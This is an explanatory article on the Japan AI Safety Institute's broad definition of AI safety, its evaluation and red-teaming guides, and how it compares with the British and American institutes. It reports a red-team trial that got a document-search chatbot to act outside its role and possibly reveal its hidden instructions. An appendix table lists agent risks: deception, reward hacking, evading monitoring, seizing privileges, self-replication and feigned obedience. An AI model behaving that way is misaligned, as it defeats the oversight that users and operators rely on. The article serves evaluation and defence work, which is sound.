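# The Japan AI Safety Institute's broad conception of AI safety

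## What does the Japan AI Safety Institute mean by "AI safety"?

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) is a Japanese government body that works out how to evaluate artificial intelligence systems and publishes guidance for the companies that build and supply them. It opened in February 2024, after similar institutes in Britain and the United States. J-AISI uses "AI safety" to describe the condition of a system that is safe, fair, secure and transparent, protects privacy and respects human rights. A chatbot that leaks a customer's address fails to meet this definition, as does one that explains how to make a nerve agent. Elsewhere, people often use the term only for dangers on the scale of the nerve agent.

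### Origin and role

The institute came out of Japan's diplomacy on AI. In May 2023 the G7 countries, chaired by Japan, began the Hiroshima AI Process, a round of talks on rules for advanced AI. By October they had agreed on guiding principles and a code of conduct for developers, and in December they added a wider policy framework. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida announced the institute that month, according to the timeline in the Japan AI Safety Institute's introductory slides, *AI Safety Institute (AISI)* (2024). Digital Watch's *Japan to Establish AI Safety Institute in January 2024* also reported that experts had drafted ten principles for AI companies. The institute later based its definition of AI safety on a government list of ten principles.

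The institute opened on 14 February 2024, later than planned. According to *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), a release from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), it is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government-funded body. Its provisional duties were to research standards for evaluating AI safety, study evaluation methods and work with foreign institutes. None of these duties gives it power over companies. J-AISI advises the government, collects knowledge from industry and universities, and describes itself in its slides as "not an R&D organization".

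Its structure spreads across much of the Japanese state. METI named nine ministries and agencies at the launch, including the police and the defence ministry. By August 2025 the Japan AI Safety Institute (2025) counted twelve, the ministries of health, agriculture and land having joined. Five organisations work with them under a partnership agreement:

- the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology
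- RIKEN, a research institute for the natural sciences
- the National Institute of Informatics
- the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology
- the IPA itself

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) calls itself a "virtual organization" in its *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) and concedes that its layers of governance make a quick response difficult. A council led by the Cabinet Office considers government policy, a steering committee under J-AISI's director oversees the projects, and six teams at the IPA do the daily work. The police, the defence ministry and the agriculture ministry must all be able to use the term "AI safety", so its meaning is unlikely to stay narrow, although J-AISI does not give this as the reason for its breadth.

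### The definition, clause by clause

The current wording stands in the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド* (2026), version 1.20 of its guide to evaluating AI systems. The definition is one long sentence. It starts from a human-centric way of thinking and then describes a state with several properties, most of them paired with a risk:

- Safety and fairness, to reduce the "societal risks" that come with using AI.
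- Privacy protection, to prevent improper use of personal information.
- Security, to deal with weaknesses in AI systems and attacks from outside.
- Transparency, which here means that people can verify the system and receive suitable information about it.

The transparency clause includes no danger of its own, probably for a practical reason. In the September 2024 edition of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI セーフティに関する評価観点ガイド*, J-AISI explained that a verifiable system makes the other checks possible. The Japanese wording of the definition is the same in both editions, although between them J-AISI extended the guide from systems built on large language models to agents that plan and act with some autonomy.

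The definition's scope depends largely on the term "societal risks". According to a note to the definition, which J-AISI credits to a British government paper, these also include physical, psychological and economic risks. Neither the definition nor the note mentions catastrophic risk, mass casualties or loss of human control over AI, and neither sets a threshold of severity. The wording does not exclude catastrophes, because the note does not present its list as complete and a catastrophe would be a physical risk.

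The phrase also appears throughout the AI Guidelines for Business, the government's voluntary guidelines for companies that develop, provide or use AI. J-AISI takes most of its vocabulary from these guidelines. In version 1.1, the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), which issues them jointly with METI, gives intellectual property infringement and the production and spread of false information as examples of new societal risks from generative AI.

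### Two Japanese words for "safety"

Japanese has two terms here where English has one. The broader term is AIセーフティ, in which *sēfuti* is the English word "safety" written in Japanese script. The other is 安全性 (*anzensei*), the established Japanese noun for being safe. J-AISI warns readers of the guide that 安全性 is only one element of AIセーフティ. A system that gives harmless answers but keeps no records for checking how it reached them could satisfy 安全性 and still fall short of AIセーフティ.

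The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the official English translation of version 1.10, defines "AI Safety" as a state that maintains "safety and fairness". This looks circular because English uses "safety" for two different words in the Japanese original. The translation mostly capitalizes the umbrella term, but "AI Safety" and "AI safety" both occur within the paragraph on the purpose of evaluation. The cover refers readers to the original text for accuracy, and they need it to see this distinction. The English status report of March 2026 words the definition more smoothly but still uses "safety" for both terms.

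### The six key elements

J-AISI calls the six components of AI safety its key elements (重要要素). The guide defines each one, taking the definitions from the AI Guidelines for Business.

| Key element | What it requires of those who develop, provide or use AI |
|---|---|
| Human-centricity (人間中心) | Do not violate human rights that the constitution guarantees or that international norms recognise. Act so that AI extends people's abilities and lets diverse people pursue their own well-being. |
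| Safety as an element (安全性) | Do not harm the life, body or property of stakeholders. Do not harm minds or the environment either. |
| Fairness (公平性) | Try to eliminate unjust and harmful bias and discrimination, for instance by race, gender, nationality, age, political belief or religion. Where some bias is unavoidable, judge whether it is tolerable in the light of human rights and cultural diversity. |
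| Privacy protection (プライバシー保護) | Respect and protect privacy according to its importance, and obey the relevant laws. |
| Security (セキュリティ確保) | Prevent improper manipulation from causing unintended changes or stoppages in what the AI does. |
| Transparency (透明性) | Keep the system verifiable, and give stakeholders information to a reasonable extent, where it is necessary and technically possible. |

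These duties vary in strictness. The entry for the safety element is close to absolute, the one for fairness requires effort but accepts that some bias will remain, and the one for transparency has three qualifications in a single sentence. None of them distinguishes between harms by scale. The wording about life and body, for example, covers one injured user and a thousand deaths alike.

Human-centricity is both the starting premise of the definition of AI safety and one of the six elements listed. Its own entry calls it the foundation for all the other duties. This overlap does little harm, since a discriminatory system would violate both human rights and fairness, but it means that an evaluator cannot always assign a failure to a single element.

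### From ten principles to six

J-AISI arrived at the six by narrowing down the ten common principles in the AI Guidelines for Business. The ten are the six in the table plus accountability, education and literacy, fair competition, and innovation. The Guidelines single out seven of them, leaving out education, fair competition and innovation, as matters on which developers, providers and users should work together along the whole value chain, meaning the chain of businesses between the making of a model and its use.

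J-AISI sets aside the seventh, accountability, on the ground that companies secure it through the other six. They do so by confirming that measures for the six are in place, dividing up legal and practical responsibility and stating who bears it, and collecting and disclosing information where necessary. The argument works for confirming measures and disclosing information, but it is weaker for responsibility, because a system can meet all six requirements while its developer and its provider still disagree about which of them must compensate an injured user. J-AISI also cites "recent international trends" in support of the final six, without saying which trends.

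Digital Watch's account of the draft principles mentions "human controllability" alongside human-centredness, safety and transparency. None of the ten published principles is called "human controllability", though the text may cover the idea under another heading.

The Guidelines have no legal force. One Asia Lawyers' newsletter *グローバルビジネスと人権* (2026) describes a two-layer system. The first layer is Japan's AI Act of 2025, which contains no penalties and has only one article, out of 28, that is in substance addressed to companies. The second is soft law such as the Guidelines, which covers what the Act leaves out. A Japanese company that ignores the six elements therefore breaks no AI-specific rule, although it may well break privacy or product liability law.

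### The human-centric idea

The oldest part of the definition dates from March 2019, when the Japanese government adopted principles for a society that uses AI widely. The *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* rests on three values: human dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Under its human-centric principle, AI must not infringe the fundamental rights that the constitution and international standards guarantee. AI should also expand what people can do and help them pursue their own idea of well-being. The document raises concerns about people depending too heavily on AI or using it to manipulate others' decisions, and says that people must judge and decide for themselves how to use it.

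J-AISI cites this text in its entry on human-centricity, alongside the newer version in the Guidelines. MIC describes the Guidelines as a merger of three earlier Japanese guidelines, based on the 2019 principles.

The 2019 text has seven principles: human-centricity, education and literacy, privacy, security, fair competition, innovation, and a combined principle of fairness, accountability and transparency. The Guidelines keep the first six, split the combined principle into three, and add safety, for a total of ten. Safety had no heading in 2019, when the drafters touched on it mainly under security. The Japanese conception therefore included fairness and privacy before it made safety (安全性) a separate principle.

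### Where the definition first appeared

J-AISI credits its definition of AI safety to the AI Guidelines for Business. Version 1.20 of the guide cites version 1.2 of the Guidelines, and the September 2024 edition cited version 1.0. That earlier edition gave a page number for every other definition J-AISI took from the Guidelines, but none for the definition of AI safety. J-AISI removed all the page numbers in version 1.20.

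A missing page number suggests that J-AISI assembled the sentence from several passages rather than copying it from one. The passages are older than J-AISI, which opened four weeks after the draft Guidelines of 19 January 2024. DataGuidance's *Japan* (2024), a legal news note on that draft, shows the ministries already asking companies to put people at the centre and to ensure safety and fairness while reducing social risks, which is nearly how J-AISI's definition opens. Most likely, the Guidelines supplied the substance and much of the phrasing, and J-AISI joined the pieces under the name AIセーフティ in September 2024.

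The two texts are not independent. J-AISI and METI jointly run the study group that revises the Guidelines, so J-AISI helps revise the document it cites as its authority.

### How far the term stretches

The six elements describe the condition that J-AISI wants AI systems to be in. Its *AMAIS* (Activity Map on AI Safety), a discussion paper published in February 2025, gives a much wider picture of the work involved. It sets out fifteen activities under the goals of safety, inclusivity and innovation, all drawn from the outcomes of the Hiroshima AI Process and the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Some are widely seen as part of AI safety, such as evaluation, security and sharing information about incidents. Others are broader, including "Ensuring Inclusive Access", "Human Capital Investment & Education" and "Realizing Opportunities & Transformations", which covers manufacturing, logistics, healthcare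 and start-ups.

The four principles that J-AISI left out of the key elements all appear on the map. Education has its own activity, innovation is one of the three goals, accountability appears under both transparency and governance, and fair competition is among the terms for work on policy frameworks.

The map also covers the gravest dangers. The example terms for one activity, "Addressing Societal Risks" (a phrase from the definition), include artificial general intelligence, the management of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and AI in critical infrastructure. The same entry also includes profiling, the manipulation of behaviour and the future of the job market, and its terms are not ordered by severity. Alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, appears as a single term listed under evaluation.

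J-AISI added a list of problems with the field's vocabulary, including terms with overlapping meanings. Its example is "red teaming", which cybersecurity and AI safety use differently. "Safety" would have been an equally good example. In a disclaimer, J-AISI says the map is meant to support international discussion and does not indicate what any institute should do. The entry on CBRN risks is good evidence that J-AISI considers them part of AI safety, but it doesn't show that anyone at the IPA works on them.

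## How do the institute's guides turn the definition into tests?

J-AISI puts its definition into practice through two guides for companies. One sets out what to check in an AI system, and the other explains red teaming, which means testing a system's protections from an attacker's point of view. J-AISI later released a free software tool, in September 2025. Companies use the guides and the tool on their own products and decide for themselves what result is good enough.

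### The evaluation guide

The *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety*, which also contains the definition, has had three versions. Version 1.00, dated 18 September 2024 on the Japan AI Safety Institute's page for the guide, covered LLM systems (AI systems with a large language model as a component). Version 1.10, of March 2025, added checks for systems that also handle images and other media. Version 1.20, dated 7 July 2026 on the same page, added agents.

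For the March 2025 revision, staff searched research papers published since 2022, according to the Japan AI Safety Institute's summary of the guide. They added a check for whether a system favours one gender, age group or race when it draws people in a given occupation. Another check concerns objects that usually appear together, since a model may, for example, recognise a pacifier less reliably when there is no baby in the picture.

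The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) wrote the guide for developers and providers of AI, particularly the managers who oversee building and supplying a system and the executives responsible for its safety, staffing and funding. The managers also do most of the evaluating. J-AISI recommends adding experts who did not work on the system, from inside or outside the company, because they are more objective. It treats third-party evaluation as a supplement, which some firms in Japan already offer but is still uncommon. It expects this kind of evaluation to develop as auditing did in accounting.

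Evaluation should happen repeatedly, at "reasonable" points in the system's life. Its object changes along the way:

- While a developer collects and prepares data, the evaluator examines the data.
- After training, the evaluator examines the model's output.
- Once a provider builds the model into a product, the evaluator examines the whole system, including any outside databases that feed it, and continues to do so while people use it.

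The methods are both technical and managerial. Technical evaluation uses automated tools, red teaming, benchmarks, and inspection of settings and logs. Managerial evaluation assesses the company itself through staff exercises and a review of its policies and documents. J-AISI cautions that tools alone cannot cover every perspective.

### From six elements to twelve perspectives

The six key elements are too general to test directly. J-AISI therefore collected items from the AI Guidelines for Business and American, British and Singaporean documents, kept those that relate to at least one element, and grouped them under headings it calls evaluation perspectives. Ten perspectives apply to LLM systems, and two more, under the joint heading "observation and control", apply only to agents.

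| Evaluation perspective | What the evaluator hopes to find | Key elements |
|---|---|---|
| Control of harmful output | The system keeps abusive language and information useful for crime or terrorism out of its answers. | Human-centricity, safety, fairness |
| Prevention of false information and manipulation | There is a mechanism for checking facts, and users make their own decisions. | Human-centricity, safety, transparency |
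| Fairness and inclusion | Answers are free of harmful bias, and all users can understand them. | Human-centricity, fairness, transparency |
| High-risk and unintended use | People stay safe when the stakes are high or when someone uses the system for an unplanned purpose. | Human-centricity, safety |
| Privacy protection | Protection matches the importance of the data. | Privacy |
| Security | Improper manipulation does not leak secrets, alter the system or stop it. | Security |
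| Explainability | Users can see the grounds for an answer, as far as is technically reasonable. | Transparency |
| Robustness | Output stays stable when input is garbled, mistaken or hostile. | Safety, transparency |
| Data quality | The data are sound and their origin is on record. | Safety, fairness, transparency |
| Verifiability | Logs and documents show how the system came about and how it behaves. | Transparency |
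| Observation and control: autonomous behaviour | The agent's actions stay in line with the user's goal. | Human-centricity, security, transparency |
| Observation and control: interaction with the external environment | The agent's dealings with tools, machines and other agents cause no unexpected harm. | Safety, privacy, security, transparency |

J-AISI links transparency to eight perspectives, safety to six, human-centricity to five, fairness and security to three each, and privacy to two. These counts are a poor measure of importance, because J-AISI draws some links loosely and omits others. It links robustness to transparency, reasoning that stable output helps users understand how the system works. But it does not link data quality to privacy, even though one data-quality check is whether the data contain personal information.

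For each perspective, J-AISI describes the desired state, the risks and sample checks. It introduces each list of checks with "for example" and says that the perspectives themselves are not exhaustive. Many checks don't specify what counts as passing. One check is to measure how harmful the system's output is and confirm that there is no problem with the score, but J-AISI gives no figure for an acceptable score.

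### A worked example: the company chatbot

Suppose a company gives its staff a chatbot that uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The software searches internal documents for passages relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. An employee asks how much leave a new parent can take.

**Misinformation.** The guide suggests scoring four relationships:

- how relevant the answer is to the question
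- how relevant the retrieved passages are to the question
- whether the answer agrees with the passages
- whether the passages agree with a correct answer that the evaluator has prepared

Together, the scores help locate a fault. If the search finds last year's leave rules and the model repeats them accurately, the first three scores are high and only the fourth shows the error. If the search finds the current rules but the model invents a number, the third score drops. J-AISI warns that the documents and the prepared answers must be true, which no score can guarantee.

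**Fairness.** The evaluator repeats the question for employees of different nationalities or ages. The answer should not change if the rule is the same for everyone. The evaluator also checks whether the chatbot refuses to go along with prejudiced questions and whether its answers are easy to read.

To test **privacy**, the evaluator asks about a named colleague's leave. The chatbot should not reveal anything it is designed to protect. Private information could come from the documents the chatbot searches, which may include personnel files, as well as from the model itself. A harder test is whether several answers that are harmless individually together identify someone in the model's training data.

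If the chatbot can show its sources, the evaluator tests explainability by confirming that this feature works across many different questions. An employee who can open the passage behind the answer may notice that the rules are out of date.

In an annex to the *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), the Japan AI Safety Institute tells each organisation to define the level it requires for each perspective, according to the system and the information it handles. The institute's sample report sets these levels for a chatbot that helps a company's staff with security work. The required level for preventing misinformation is high, because a wrong answer could lead to a security incident at a client. The level for privacy is medium, because the database excludes sensitive personal information but allows other personal details needed for work. Explainability is also medium, because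 staff need to see the source passage but answers do not go straight to clients. Fairness is low, because employees use the chatbot only to gather information internally.

That last rating would be hard to defend for the leave chatbot, because a biased answer could make an employee lose part of an entitlement. The definition lists the six elements without ranking them, but a company can give any of them a low priority if it can justify the choice to itself.

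### The agent revision

An agent can send emails, change databases or operate machines, so an evaluator has to check what it does as well as what it writes. J-AISI collected more than 200 risk descriptions from 34 documents. It sorted them into risks that arise in a component of the system, such as false information in an agent's memory, and impacts, such as a leak of personal data. It then assigned them to the existing perspectives or the two new ones.

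J-AISI also drew up a general design for agent systems, to make gaps in the list easier to spot. The design has three layers:

- the application through which people give instructions
- the agent system, which perceives, decides and acts
- the environment of outside data, tools, machines and other agents

The search found no agent risks for data quality or verifiability. This may partly reflect how J-AISI sorted the risks, since it put corrupted memory under autonomous behaviour. The guide's summary gives sample agent checks for misinformation and robustness, but the corresponding chapters of the guide contain none.

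J-AISI's approach to agents combines prevention, observation and control. Take an agent that tidies a company's files:

- **Prevention** happens at the design stage. The company gives the agent access only to the folders it needs.
- **Observation** happens while the agent runs. The company logs its actions and watches for risky ones, such as deleting files, and for a gradual drift away from the original task.
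- **Control** means that someone can stop or correct the agent when monitoring reveals a problem.

The earlier guide relied mainly on prevention. J-AISI added observation and control because an agent acts in long chains of steps that designers cannot fully foresee. Evaluators can check much of the prevention on paper by comparing design documents and permissions with a checklist. To check observation and control, they need a realistic test environment where they can see whether an alarm goes off and whether a person can halt the agent.

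Human intervention is the weak point of this scheme. J-AISI itself lists the risk that an overactive agent will set off more alerts than its human supervisors can handle. The guide also recommends being able to obtain the text in which a model reasons towards its next action, but acknowledges an argument that companies should not collect or store it, for safety reasons. As a compromise, it suggests encrypting the records and opening them only if something goes wrong.

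### Red teaming

J-AISI's second guide, also from September 2024, covers red teaming, which tests a system against what a determined attacker would try. Checklists and prepared questions tend to miss such attacks. The English summary of the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) divides the work into three stages of five steps each.

1. **Planning and preparation.** The managers of the system propose the exercise, find a budget and appoint a red team, which includes people who plan and carry out attacks and experts on AI systems. A company without the skills can hire outsiders. The team plans the work, prepares the test environment, warns the departments concerned and agrees whom to call if something breaks.
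2. **Planning and conducting attacks.** The team works out what could go wrong, given the system's design, its use, the information it holds and the evaluation perspectives. It turns these risks into specific attack scenarios, carries them out, keeps records and restores any settings it has changed.
3. **Reporting and improvement.** The team analyses the results and has colleagues check its report for factual errors. The managers then write a final report, decide what to fix first and follow up on the repairs.

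The definition of AI safety is used in the second stage, through the evaluation perspectives. A company should run its first exercise before releasing the system and repeat it periodically afterwards. J-AISI wrote the March 2025 version for LLM systems, but its 2026 evaluation guide also refers agent developers to it for help with defending against attacks.

### The March 2025 trial

J-AISI tested the method on a chatbot that searches documents, because Japanese companies were likely to adopt such systems. J-AISI's status report calls the chatbot a prototype, but the sample documents from the trial present it as already in service at a company, so that readers can use them as templates.

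The testers derived 21 attack scenarios from seven risk scenarios, then left out three of the 21. They carried out 100 attack procedures, 61 of them prepared in advance and the rest adapted or added during testing. Six succeeded, and a seventh may have. The testers traced these results to three weaknesses: users could get the chatbot to follow instructions outside its intended role, it did not properly filter confidential documents, and it might reveal its hidden instructions.

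To rate a weakness, the testers gave one to three points for its impact on the system and one to three for how feasible an attack would be, then added the two. A total of five or six is high, three or four is medium, and two is low. Filtering, for instance, scored two on each scale, for a total of four. Of the three weaknesses, the first two rated medium and the third low. The sample report concludes that the system was robust overall and needed no emergency repairs.

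The trial is better evidence that the procedure works than that the chatbot was safe. J-AISI planted a misfiled confidential document and a tampered one so that attacks could succeed. It also did not test whether the chatbot's answers were true, even though it had set a high required level for preventing misinformation.

The testers also covered only five of the ten perspectives: harmful output, misinformation, privacy, security and robustness. They set aside fairness and high-risk use because the required levels were low, and explainability, data quality and verifiability fall outside red teaming. A company that relied on red teaming alone would test only part of what J-AISI means by AI safety.

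### The evaluation tool

Companies using either guide have to write their own test questions, which takes expertise. In September 2025 J-AISI released a free, open-source tool that supplies some questions, and its April 2026 report describes how the tool works. The tool handles systems that take in and produce text, and covers the ten perspectives for LLM systems.

The tool came with 258 questions for automated testing. Each has a description of a good answer, and a second AI model judges whether the system's answer fits it. Another 92 questions form a checklist for a human evaluator and cover matters that cannot be learned from a chatbot's answers, such as who is responsible for operating the system. The tool combines the results into a score for each perspective and displays the scores as a chart. Companies can replace some or all of the questions with their own.

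J-AISI sets no pass mark, explaining that the level of safety a system needs varies too much between uses and sectors. It intends the scores mainly for comparing the same system before and after a change. This is reasonable for a general tool, but it means that a company cannot use a score to prove that its product is safe.

### Who uses the guides?

The clearest evidence of use comes from a task force that J-AISI set up in October 2025. Its members include NTT, NEC, Fujitsu, Microsoft, Nomura Research Institute, Preferred Networks and Citadel AI. They tried the tool, met monthly until March 2026 and reported what they found. About 100 people attended a public meeting on the work in February 2026. J-AISI chose the members from companies already interested in the tool, so their participation is weak evidence of how many others use the tool or the guides.

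Their main complaint was that companies do not know how much testing is enough to satisfy customers, auditors or their own management. Many members thought this uncertainty could stall AI adoption, or lead companies to adopt AI without enough scrutiny. They asked for a distinction between the minimum evidence a company must keep and the evidence it would ideally keep. They also pointed out that a model can answer the same question differently each time, so a single test run may be misleading.

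Some of the criticism concerned the definition itself. Members reported that people in the industry disagree about what "AI safety" covers. J-AISI includes security, but many companies treat safety and security as separate fields with separate staff and checklists, and some members found that division easier to understand. For them, the broad definition makes it harder to decide who should test what.

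The guides are voluntary. J-AISI presents them as basic ideas for companies to consult, and in its red-teaming annex it invites organisations to adapt the procedure to their needs.

More specific standards may come from work on individual sectors. In March 2025 J-AISI set up a working group to test AI safety evaluation in business, with more than 30 organisations taking part. It has sub-groups for healthcare, robotics, data quality and conformity assessment (checking products or organisations against a standard). Each sub-group selects real uses of AI and evaluates them. Healthcare is a natural place to start because a hospital needs to know what error rate is tolerable in a particular clinical task, and neither the general guide nor the tool provides that.

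## Where does catastrophic risk fit, and how do Britain and the United States differ?

J-AISI's evaluation guide covers frontier risk, meaning severe harm from the most capable models, such as help with mass-casualty weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control. The guide has no separate heading for this risk, but one check concerns weapons, and an appendix on agents describes several ways humans could lose control. The British and American institutes focus mainly on these dangers.

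### Weapons information as a test item

The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI) places its check on weapons under the control of harmful output. An evaluator gives the system test questions that contain or invite dangerous material, and checks that it refuses or leaves the material out. J-AISI gives two examples of such material, without ranking them. One is information that could serve cyberattacks, terrorism or other crimes, or chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) purposes. The other is language that could distress a user, such as discriminatory remarks. Under data quality, evaluators separately check whether the system's data include information useful for cyberattacks or terrorism.

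A refusal shows that a safeguard worked on the questions asked, but it reveals little about what the model could explain to someone who got past the safeguard. Testers of frontier models therefore also measure the underlying ability, for example by turning the safeguards off and seeing how much the model helps with a dangerous task. A company that builds a chatbot on another firm's model can rarely do this, so the refusal test suits most of J-AISI's readers. It is too weak for a developer deciding whether to release a new frontier model.

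### Direct effects first

J-AISI limits the guide mainly to direct effects on end users and on whatever the system connects to, such as networks, databases and outside services. Its examples are a user who suffers discrimination because of biased output and one hurt by abusive language. In July 2026 it added in a footnote that evaluators of agents should also consider indirect effects "as appropriate".

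The weapons check fits this scope poorly. A person who gets help with a nerve agent is the end user, and the victims may never have used the system. J-AISI justifies the check by citing the danger to users and "other stakeholders", which goes beyond its own statement of scope.

It calls the wider effects of AI on society "socio-technical problems". It considers them important to evaluate but leaves the method for further study, because experts in Japan and abroad are still debating it. An October 2025 report on AI's specific influence was a first step. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute, its staff went beyond the direct effects in the guide and investigated concrete threats that AI poses to society. The results are meant as groundwork for evaluations organised by impact.

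The July 2026 guide lists some of these effects as risks of agents, including job losses, political manipulation and growing loneliness. The accompanying checks are modest, such as whether the company warns users that they may become emotionally dependent on an agent, and whether the agent is kept from risky tasks like publishing material to sway public opinion. J-AISI still leaves the evaluation of society-wide harm for later.

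### Loss of control in the appendix

The appendix to the July 2026 guide contains the fullest treatment of frontier risk in J-AISI's guidance. These entries come from its two tables of agent risks:

| Risk | J-AISI's description, in short | Evaluation perspective |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | The agent's goals or values differ from what people intend, because of badly set goals or skewed training data. | Explainability |
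| Deceptive answers | The agent deliberately misleads the user. This includes reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task as intended. | Explainability |
| Evasion of safeguards | The agent gets around filters, permissions or monitoring and may become uncontrollable. | Autonomous behaviour |
| Seizure of privileges | The agent overwrites its permissions or impersonates someone with more authority. | Autonomous behaviour |
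| Self-replication | Copies of the agent multiply beyond control. | Autonomous behaviour |
| Manipulation of trust | The agent pretends to be obedient in order to get around safety measures. | Autonomous behaviour |
| Hostile action | The agent attacks or obstructs others, possibly through its own reasoning and without an attacker's involvement. | Autonomous behaviour |

Researchers who study loss of control would recognise every row. J-AISI's sources for the revision included the 2026 International AI Safety Report and the British institute's documentation for testing agents.

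In the last column, J-AISI links neither explainability nor autonomous behaviour to safety as an element (安全性). An agent that copies itself beyond control would therefore fail on AI safety in the broad sense (AIセーフティ) but not, formally, on 安全性. However, J-AISI notes that it marks only direct links for the perspectives specific to agents.

J-AISI also describes these risks at roughly the scale of a single company. For self-replication, it mentions exhausted computing resources and unexpected chain reactions. The corresponding checks are mostly the logs, monitoring and human intervention that it recommends for any agent. It also recommends that the company record how many agents are running and make sure that an agent operating machinery cannot bypass the machine's safety devices.

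These checks examine the company's controls. They do not measure a model's ability or tendency to deceive people, escape monitoring or copy itself, which a frontier tester would want to know about before the model reaches any company.

### Britain: a broad definition and a narrow job

J-AISI's note on "societal risks" cites the British paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (November 2023), which defines AI safety about as broadly as J-AISI does. The British definition covers understanding, preventing and reducing physical, psychological, social and economic harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, at any scale from one person to the whole world.

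The same paper gave the British institute the much narrower job of studying the most advanced systems, so that rapid progress would not take Britain or humanity by surprise. Its testing priorities were abilities with both peaceful and harmful uses, effects on society, the security of the systems, and loss of control.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. This moved the British institute further from J-AISI, which treats fairness as a key element of AI safety. J-AISI was still citing the 2023 paper in July 2026.

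Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, recently compared the hacking abilities of open models, which anyone can download, with those of closed ones. Two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. This matters for catastrophic risk because a developer cannot withdraw an open model once people have copied it. The institute still studies social effects too, and has run large experiments on how chatbots persuade people.

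Britain's institute tests some models before their release. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit these tests with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities, but note that the institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and depends on developers' goodwill.

That access came into question in autumn 2026, when news reports said the White House had restricted it. Britain's AI minister then confirmed that the country would keep early access, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as on a delicate path as calls for regulation grow. The institute does not want to impose rules. In its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it offers to help the industry develop technical standards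 and warns that some risks now arise while companies are still developing their models.

### The United States: from safety to standards and security

The American institute began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It became the industry's main contact in government and was to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate models for threats to national security. Its priorities were cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and it was also to assess AI systems from rival countries.

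J-AISI says the American scope has expanded to include national security. The scope also narrowed, since CAISI's new tasks did not include fairness or privacy. NIST covers both in its general framework for managing AI risks, which J-AISI used as a source for its guide.

In October 2026 the British institute listed a "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence" among its partners, which appears to be another new name for CAISI. American testing also has critics. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) argues that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current tests and of how the United States governs new risks.

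### Definition, mandate, access or staff?

| | J-AISI | AI Security Institute | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main work | Guides, standards and evaluation methods for companies in general | Research and tests on frontier models | Security evaluations of advanced models, and standards |
| Fairness and privacy | Key elements | Outside the main focus | Covered elsewhere in NIST |
| Access to models | Still exploring cooperation with companies on evaluation in March 2026 | Voluntary, including before release | Voluntary agreements |
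| Staff in March 2026, by J-AISI's count | About 30, some of them part-time | About 200 | About 60 |

The institutes do different work because their governments gave them different jobs, and their definitions of AI safety explain little of the difference. J-AISI's definition sets no upper limit on harm, so J-AISI could run every British test of weapons knowledge or hacking ability under it. The British definition of 2023 would also have allowed the British institute to write guides on fair chatbots.

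Staff numbers matter, but they cannot be the whole explanation either. CAISI evaluates frontier models with only about twice J-AISI's staff. J-AISI also divides its 30 or so people among six teams, whose work includes international standards and coordinating business trials. It reports that AI specialists are scarce and that restrictions on civil servants' pay and conditions make hiring harder. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that the British institute has attracted top technical talent despite paying less than the private sector, so lower pay does not necessarily prevent such hiring.

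Access is probably the harder problem. Most leading developers are American. Japan relies almost entirely on foreign products for the high-performance AI central to cyber defence, according to Japan Today's *Most high-performance AI models*. In the same article, Tasuku Kashiwamura of the Daiichi Life Research Institute says Japan should prepare for the risks partly by using widely available open-source models. J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with the American developer Anthropic in October 2025. Five months later, it still wrote that Japan needed to "explore cooperation" with companies on safety evaluation, while the British and American institutes were already evaluating models with companies.

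### The case for breadth

In its March 2026 status report, J-AISI argues for a broad conception of AI safety because users find work that covers the use of AI easier to understand and adopt than work that only goes deeper into the technology. It also cites the AI Guidelines for Business, under which developers should check their data for personal information, confidential information and copyright problems. A company that follows them has to deal with data quality, an issue far removed from catastrophic risk.

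The second argument is about adoption. The Cabinet Office's introduction to the 2025 AI law says that Japan lags in developing and using AI, while many of its people worry about the risks. J-AISI presents evaluation as a way to make people confident enough to use AI more. A hospital or bank deciding whether to buy a chatbot would welcome proof that it will not help anyone build a bomb, but the buyer's confidence depends mostly on privacy, accuracy and fair treatment.

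Britain's experience also lends some support to breadth. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that the AI Security Institute now needs to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier developers, since its access to their models has been under threat. An institute that writes guides and standards for ordinary companies still has useful work to do if the developers stop cooperating.

A country can protect fairness and privacy without giving the job to its AI safety institute. Britain has a separate data protection regulator, and the United States has the rest of NIST. The case for dividing the work this way is strongest where the other bodies are strong. However, a company must then combine advice from several places, which it doesn't have to do with J-AISI's single list of perspectives.

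### The case against

J-AISI has so few staff that covering many topics may leave less attention for catastrophic risk. Its plans for the coming years include work on frontier misuse, but also benchmarks for individual industries, information on incidents in power grids and transport, technical support for government investigations of deepfakes and copyright infringement, and training for emerging countries. J-AISI can reply that it shares the work with five research bodies, and that some of its guidance applies to both everyday and catastrophic risks. For example, a way to halt a misbehaving agent is useful whether the agent is deleting a company's files or attacking a power station.

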